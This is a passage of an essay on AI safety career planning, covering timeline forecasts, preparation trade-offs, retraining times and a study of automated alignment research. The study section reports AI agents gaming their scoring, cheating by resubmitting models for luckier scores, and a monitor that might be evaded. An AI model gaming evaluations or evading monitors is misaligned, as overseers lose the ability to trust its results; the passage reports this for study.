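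Writing skills seem to be useful soonest in legislatures. A member of Congress who has just joined a committee may need a staffer to explain an AI bill in two pages by the next morning, and many jobs like that don't require a security clearance. The graduate's second offer would give her practice writing for readers who aren't engineers, although she would also have to understand the technology well enough not to mislead them.

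The graduate might not need to change jobs to become useful. In November, members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, which already has more than two dozen members. When an AI system malfunctions, the members plan to use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to work out what went wrong and advise Congress. If she took the interpretability job and spent a few days a year answering questions from a member's office, its staff would know to call her when a system malfunctioned.

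## How much time there is, and how long it takes to specialise

Someone who joins a ministry as a hedge may need ten years to reach a senior post, while an experienced operations manager may be able to start working in AI safety within months. Whether either plan makes sense depends on how long people can still affect what happens with AI. Forecasts differ by decades, partly because forecasters have different events in mind.

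### What the forecasts are about

The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI companies will have an "automated coder", defined as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update moved the project's timelines slightly earlier again.

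Other forecasts are about broader abilities. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus predict the date of the first general AI system, which must, among other things, be able to guide a robot in assembling a complicated model car. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In Forethought's essay, Ord forecasts transformative AI, by which he roughly means AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

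| Forecaster | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | A leading AI company would rather lose its engineers than its AI | Mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI is as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Metaculus users (July 2026) | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI outperforms strong professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

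The medians leave out most of the uncertainty. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely year for expert-level AI to arrive, but gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of his forecast, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's runs from 3 to 100 years. Ord imagines a policymaker hearing Kokotajlo's forecast and concluding that nobody has any idea, since AI could arrive anywhere from next year to six presidential terms from now, with a one-in-five chance that it falls outside even this range.

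Ord thinks everyone should have a broad forecast of this kind. Well-informed people disagree, and anyone who settles on a narrow range of years has to assume that the others have worse judgment, although theirs turns out to be better about half the time. Forecasts also change quickly. In five years, the average forecast on Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about five.

The graduate can't tell from these dates how long she will have to contribute. If she mostly contributes by writing code, her value could shrink around the first date in the table, although a company that prefers its AI to its engineers might still want both. If she advises a ministry, her most important years might come much later.

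### What a slow project loses

Ord used a book to show how much the risk of being too late should matter. A book takes about five years to have much effect, because the author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for people to read it. Ord thinks there is about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI in the next five years. If the book is worthless in that case and keeps its full value otherwise,

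share of value kept = 1 − chance that AI arrives first = 1 − 0.2 = 80%

Toby Ord once assumed there was no time to write another book after *The Precipice*, his book on risks to humanity's future. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

Someone with Kokotajlo's forecast would lose considerably more. The table below compares the two forecasts, counting from March 2026, when Ord published his essay. Some figures are interpolated between the ones he gives.

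| Years until the work pays off | Value kept on Ord's forecast | Value kept on Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 90% | About 70% |
| 5 | 80% | Slightly under 50% |
| 7 | About 70% | 37% |
| 12 | 50% | Less than 24% |

On Ord's forecast, a five-year project is worth choosing over a quick one if it would otherwise do at least 1.25 times as much good. On Kokotajlo's, it would have to do about twice as much. The two forecasts therefore lead to the same choice unless the slow project's advantage falls between those figures. The loss may be smaller than Kokotajlo's column shows, because AI could match top experts some time before it transforms the world.

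Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time after accounting for AI timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next. He has no data on this, and the guess is less reassuring for someone whose options are similarly good, as the graduate's may be.

Ord also accepts that work on AI safety is worth more while few people do it. Suppose the field grows so much that the same work does half as much good in five years as it would today. On Ord's forecast, a five-year project then keeps 40% of its value, and the field's growth reduces that value more than the risk of AI arriving first does. Ord thinks growth has the larger effect in some cases. The field's growth is a reason against any long preparation, whether in management or in interpretability, though a weaker one against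 a speciality that few other people are likely to choose.

A researcher who trains for three years and works for two before transformative AI arrives has done two years of research, whereas a book that comes out a year before may have had little effect by then. In the earlier comparison in years, with four years of retraining, the specialist's advantage came in years 3 to 5 and the generalist's in years 5 to 7. The forecast affects the choice only because the window is more likely to be open in years 3 to 5 than in years 5 to 7. The break-even chance of a reversal, which was 50% with a long window, rises to about 53% on Ord's forecast and 58% on Kokotajlo's. Short timelines make both kinds of training less valuable, but have much less effect on which is better.

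Priorities are also more likely to change if there is more time. Ord points out that nine years before he wrote, nobody had built a large language model. By 2035, the leading companies, the main technology and the people in government could all be different. He concludes that people who take long timelines seriously should be less excited about work that depends on the details of today's world. If the graduate thinks she has until 2040, she should expect more reversals than someone who thinks they have until 2030, so general skills are worth more to her.

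### Which work belongs early

In July 2014, when most people thought advanced AI was further away than they do now, Ord asked in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* when a given amount of work does the most to prevent human extinction and similar disasters. He thought people see the near future more clearly than the distant future. Someone might therefore spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learn that others would have done the work anyway or that regulation mattered more. She could have chosen better if she had put in the same effort ten years later.

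But Ord also described work that is worth more when done early. Changing a field's direction helps more the sooner it happens. So does any lasting improvement in a person's or an organisation's abilities, because they have longer to use it. An hour spent recruiting people early might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in stages, one after another, so somebody has to start before the answer is urgently needed. Ord was least certain about this reason, because he didn't know how many years ahead such research needed to begin.

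Ord suggested that the best career advice might change over the coming decades, from building a movement, to acquiring flexible resources such as money and influence, to specialist technical work. He thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later. This is probably the strongest statement of the case for building general skills first, but it assumed there was a lot of time left. Ord relied on surveys in which the median expert gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the most prominent researchers.

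Twelve of those years have passed, and Ord's median is now twelve years away. In 2014 he recommended more work on direction, self-improvement and growth for the next decade, and more research on specific risks after that. By that schedule, the field should already be moving towards specialist work. But a new graduate is only starting her career, which is still the best time for her to improve her abilities. Ord counted only improvements that last and need little upkeep. Learning to manage people or design a good experiment would qualify, but learning the quirks of one interpretability method might not.

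He also allowed for some early specialist research, because people may need it to learn whether a risk is real and to attract other researchers. An interpretability group that tests a new method does some of this, even if the method turns out to be useless.

### A sprint or a slower start

In 2026, a first-year university student posted a calculation on the forum LessWrong that strongly favours slow preparation. The student compared a sprint, meaning full-time study of machine learning followed by alignment research as soon as possible, with staying at university, building foundations and perhaps helping the field to grow. The student invented these values for the results:

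| | Short timelines | Medium timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 5 | 2 |
| Slower investment | 0 | 50 |

If the two timelines are equally likely, the sprint is worth 3.5 on average and the slower investment 25. If *p* is the chance of short timelines, the sprint is better only when

5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 50(1 − *p*)

which requires *p* to be above about 91%. The student's point was that people should give most weight to the scenario in which they can achieve most, even if it isn't the likeliest. Todd's comparison of a new graduate with a senior official rests on the same idea.

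The result depends almost entirely on the 50. If the slower investment were worth 10 under medium timelines, the sprint would be better once *p* exceeded about 62%. The 2 is also questionable, because it implies that someone who starts research early and then has many more years to work gains little from the experience. If she achieved 8 instead of 2, against 10 for the slower route, the sprint would be better whenever *p* was above 29%. The student admitted that the numbers were made up and asked readers to try their own.

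The calculation also depends more on how long a skill takes to learn than on what kind of skill it is. Four years of mathematics followed by a doctorate is a slow way to specialise, while someone can become useful at running events in a few months. A person who accepts the student's numbers could still take either of the graduate's offers.

### From three months to six years

A career adviser at 80,000 Hours wrote that efficient, driven people from many backgrounds can move into AI safety within three months. In the interview Qureshi summarised, Todd said people can get into operations, communications or policy roles in a couple of months, even without a background in AI. If so, retraining times of three or four years look far too long.

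But the adviser was mostly describing how people can apply skills they already have. He advises readers to do a few dozen hours of reading, try small projects, meet people in the field and apply for jobs. They should be able to talk about AI safety for half an hour with someone at a conference and seem to understand the main problems and a few possible solutions. He thinks this is enough for most jobs, but that research requires more specialised knowledge. People without relevant experience may first need a year in an intermediate job, such as software engineer or congressional staffer.

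Even experienced people can take much longer than three months. In 2023, Jim Chapman was a 57-year-old urban planning consultant with 30 years of leadership experience. By the end of 2024, he had spent about 740 hours on courses, conferences, 21 job applications and meetings with around 140 people. That is roughly four months of full-time work, spread over a much longer period. This is only one case, and a 25-year-old might find it easier or harder.

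Research fellowships are also short. MATS, one of the best known, pairs participants with experienced alignment researchers for about three months. A fellow who can already program might finish a useful experiment in that time, because her mentor can steer her towards a worthwhile question and tell her when a result looks suspicious. She would probably need years to learn to guide someone else in this way. A doctorate gives her more time to learn this, usually five or six years in the United States and three or four in Britain, though people can also learn it in a good research job.

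How long it takes to specialise depends on what a person needs to be able to do at the end. A manager who already runs projects well can probably start doing so at an AI safety organisation within months, which supports the claim that general skills keep their value when priorities change. An interpretability researcher could perhaps learn a rival method in the same time. But neither could become a trusted official or a leading expert in chip design that quickly. People who want to hedge against a reversal should therefore begin with the skills that take longest to learn, since they can pick up the others when they need them.

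People are also easier to replace in jobs that can be learned quickly. The graduate would gain little by preparing years ahead for a job that thousands of others could learn in three months, unless she became much better at it than they were.

### Research that AI agents can already do

All these training times assume that people will still be doing the work. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026) reports that in April 2026 AI agents far outperformed human researchers on one alignment task, closing 97% of a performance gap. They also found ways to exploit the scoring. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported a broader test at Anthropic.

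They asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures in small language models:

- agreeing with users' false beliefs
- obeying harmful requests that someone has disguised
- following instructions hidden in data
- seeking power
- deceiving people
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting flawed measures of success
- hiding uncertainty

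For each failure, four agents surveyed existing research, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the others' results, chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it and trained the small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result. Another AI checked the code beforehand for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model or training on the tests.

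On each test, the score was the share of the gap between the original model and perfection that the method had closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure across three to five tests, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on one test and none of it on another would score zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

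The agents reduced all ten failures. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Their best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20%.

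Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair to the researchers. The researchers had to submit an idea without testing or revising it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well partly by luck. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have had better ideas.

A second experiment avoids much of this problem. Chen and colleagues gave agents a human researcher's idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in 30 others. The agents could test and revise in both cases, and they did about equally well. For this kind of problem, a couple of years' experience seems to have added little to what the agents could find in published papers. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each would cost $960, excluding computing power for training, compared with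 $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time at the study's rate.

The agents still relied on earlier specialists' work. On the first failure in the list, 98% of their methods were versions of one published technique, in which a model learns from its own better answers. They also needed tests that somebody had already built. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no test, because they are new or seemed too minor to test for in weaker models, and that others may appear only after an AI has worked for days. An agent that can try a new method every hour has a much smaller advantage when each attempt takes a week.

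Agents also need supervision. They cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. A monitor found these cases by reading the agents' reasoning, but Chen and colleagues warn that an agent might escape detection if it tried harder.

They suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods that do well on them, and people then refine the best ones. In the earlier example of the random network, agents could check hundreds of explanations for the same fault once the specialist had turned her knowledge into a test, but somebody would still have to discover the next fault.

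### Which skills gain value

Todd uses the history of bank tellers to argue that automation often raises the value of the tasks it leaves to people, until too few of those tasks remain. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers in a typical branch from 21 to 13. But branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers grew for about two decades. Online banking then took over much more of the work, and the number of tellers fell after 2008.

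In *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)*, Todd (2025) looked for skills that are hard for AI, that people need to use AI, that produce things the world could use far more of, and that others are slow to learn. Most of the skills he chose are general, such as using AI to solve real problems, managing people, setting priorities, communicating with an audience and getting policies through a government.

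He also included true expertise, because people need experts to check what AI produces and make important decisions. But he warned that the standard for expertise will keep rising as AI improves, so people should pursue it only if they can reach the forefront quickly and stay there. He was much less confident about coding, applied mathematics, administration and routine writing, a group that also includes both general and specialist skills.

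Some of his evidence is already out of date. In June 2025, he thought AI could handle software tasks of about an hour but would find it hard, for example, to direct a novel research project. Fourteen months later, Chen and colleagues reported agents that could search the literature, choose a method and improve on it for two days. His reasoning has held up better. He expected AI to struggle where goals are vague and results take years to measure, but the agents in that study had a clear goal and received a score soon after each attempt.

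In his 2026 interview, Todd gave the example of radiologists, whom people have long expected AI to replace. They spend only about a third of their time analysing images, and American radiologists now earn around $500,000 a year. He also cautioned against looking only at which skills are becoming more valuable. A student who could become a consultant shouldn't train as a plumber just because consultants' pay may fall and plumbers' may rise, since plumbers might not earn more for many years. Similarly, if the graduate would do far more good in interpretability today, management might not catch up before her window closed, even if its value were rising faster.

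Todd advises caution about doctorates, medical degrees and other long training, but not about a year or two of preparation. He makes exceptions for people who can do useful work while they study, who expect slow progress in AI or who have few alternatives. To build general skills, he prefers small, growing organisations, because AI is taking over the routine work that large employers used to give to beginners. Both of the graduate's offers fit this advice fairly well. The first is two years of training in a working research group, and the second is at the sort of organisation he recommends.

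### Faster retraining or obsolete skills

AI may make it easier to recover from a bad choice. Todd thinks AI tutors already help people learn many subjects much faster, and that a month or two of learning to code may be worth more than it used to be, even if years of it are worth less. If the graduate could retrain that quickly, she would have less reason to hedge.

Suppose AI halved all the training times in the earlier comparison, but news of a reversal still came in year 3. The specialist would have worked for a year and a half by then. Even if the reversal made all that work worthless, the break-even chance would rise from 50% to about 71%, because the generalist would have waited longer for the news than her training would take. But if faster progress in AI also halved the wait for the news, the break-even chance would return to 50%.

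AI will probably shorten some parts of training more than others. It can explain a paper at any hour, but it can't give someone a security clearance or the trust that colleagues develop over ten years. A researcher who hands a four-hour task to an agent also misses what she would have learned by doing it herself. If she does this throughout her training, she may produce more in her first year but take longer to learn to recognise wrong answers, which is the skill she will need most when agents do the rest of the work.

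The opposite worry is that AI will learn the speciality before she does. If she started two years of training at the end of 2026, she would finish a few months after Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder. AI could take over parts of interpretability even sooner. Running a known method on a new model and adjusting it until a score improves is close to what Chen and colleagues' agents already do. Choosing what needs explaining, or noticing that the score rewards the wrong thing, is much harder to automate.

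The evidence so far doesn't show whether AI will make specialist or general skills obsolete first. Work is most exposed when someone can score the result quickly and easily, and both of the graduate's offers include plenty of such work. The second offer also involves a lot of writing and coding, so general skills aren't clearly safer. Skill at hiring people and deciding which project to drop seems likely to stay useful for longer.

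Some of the most valuable people may be specialists who can also manage. An interpretability researcher with fifty AI agents would have to divide up the work, write clear instructions and decide which results deserved her attention, much as she would with junior colleagues. Todd cites evidence that people who manage other people well are also better at managing teams of AIs. But the researcher would also need to know her subject well enough to tell when a plausible report was wrong.

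The graduate can find out some of this before she chooses. She could ask each employer which tasks its last recruit did in their first year, and which of those it now gives to an AI. If the interpretability group says it now gives nearly all of them to an AI, she should ask what it expects a new recruit to learn from instead.
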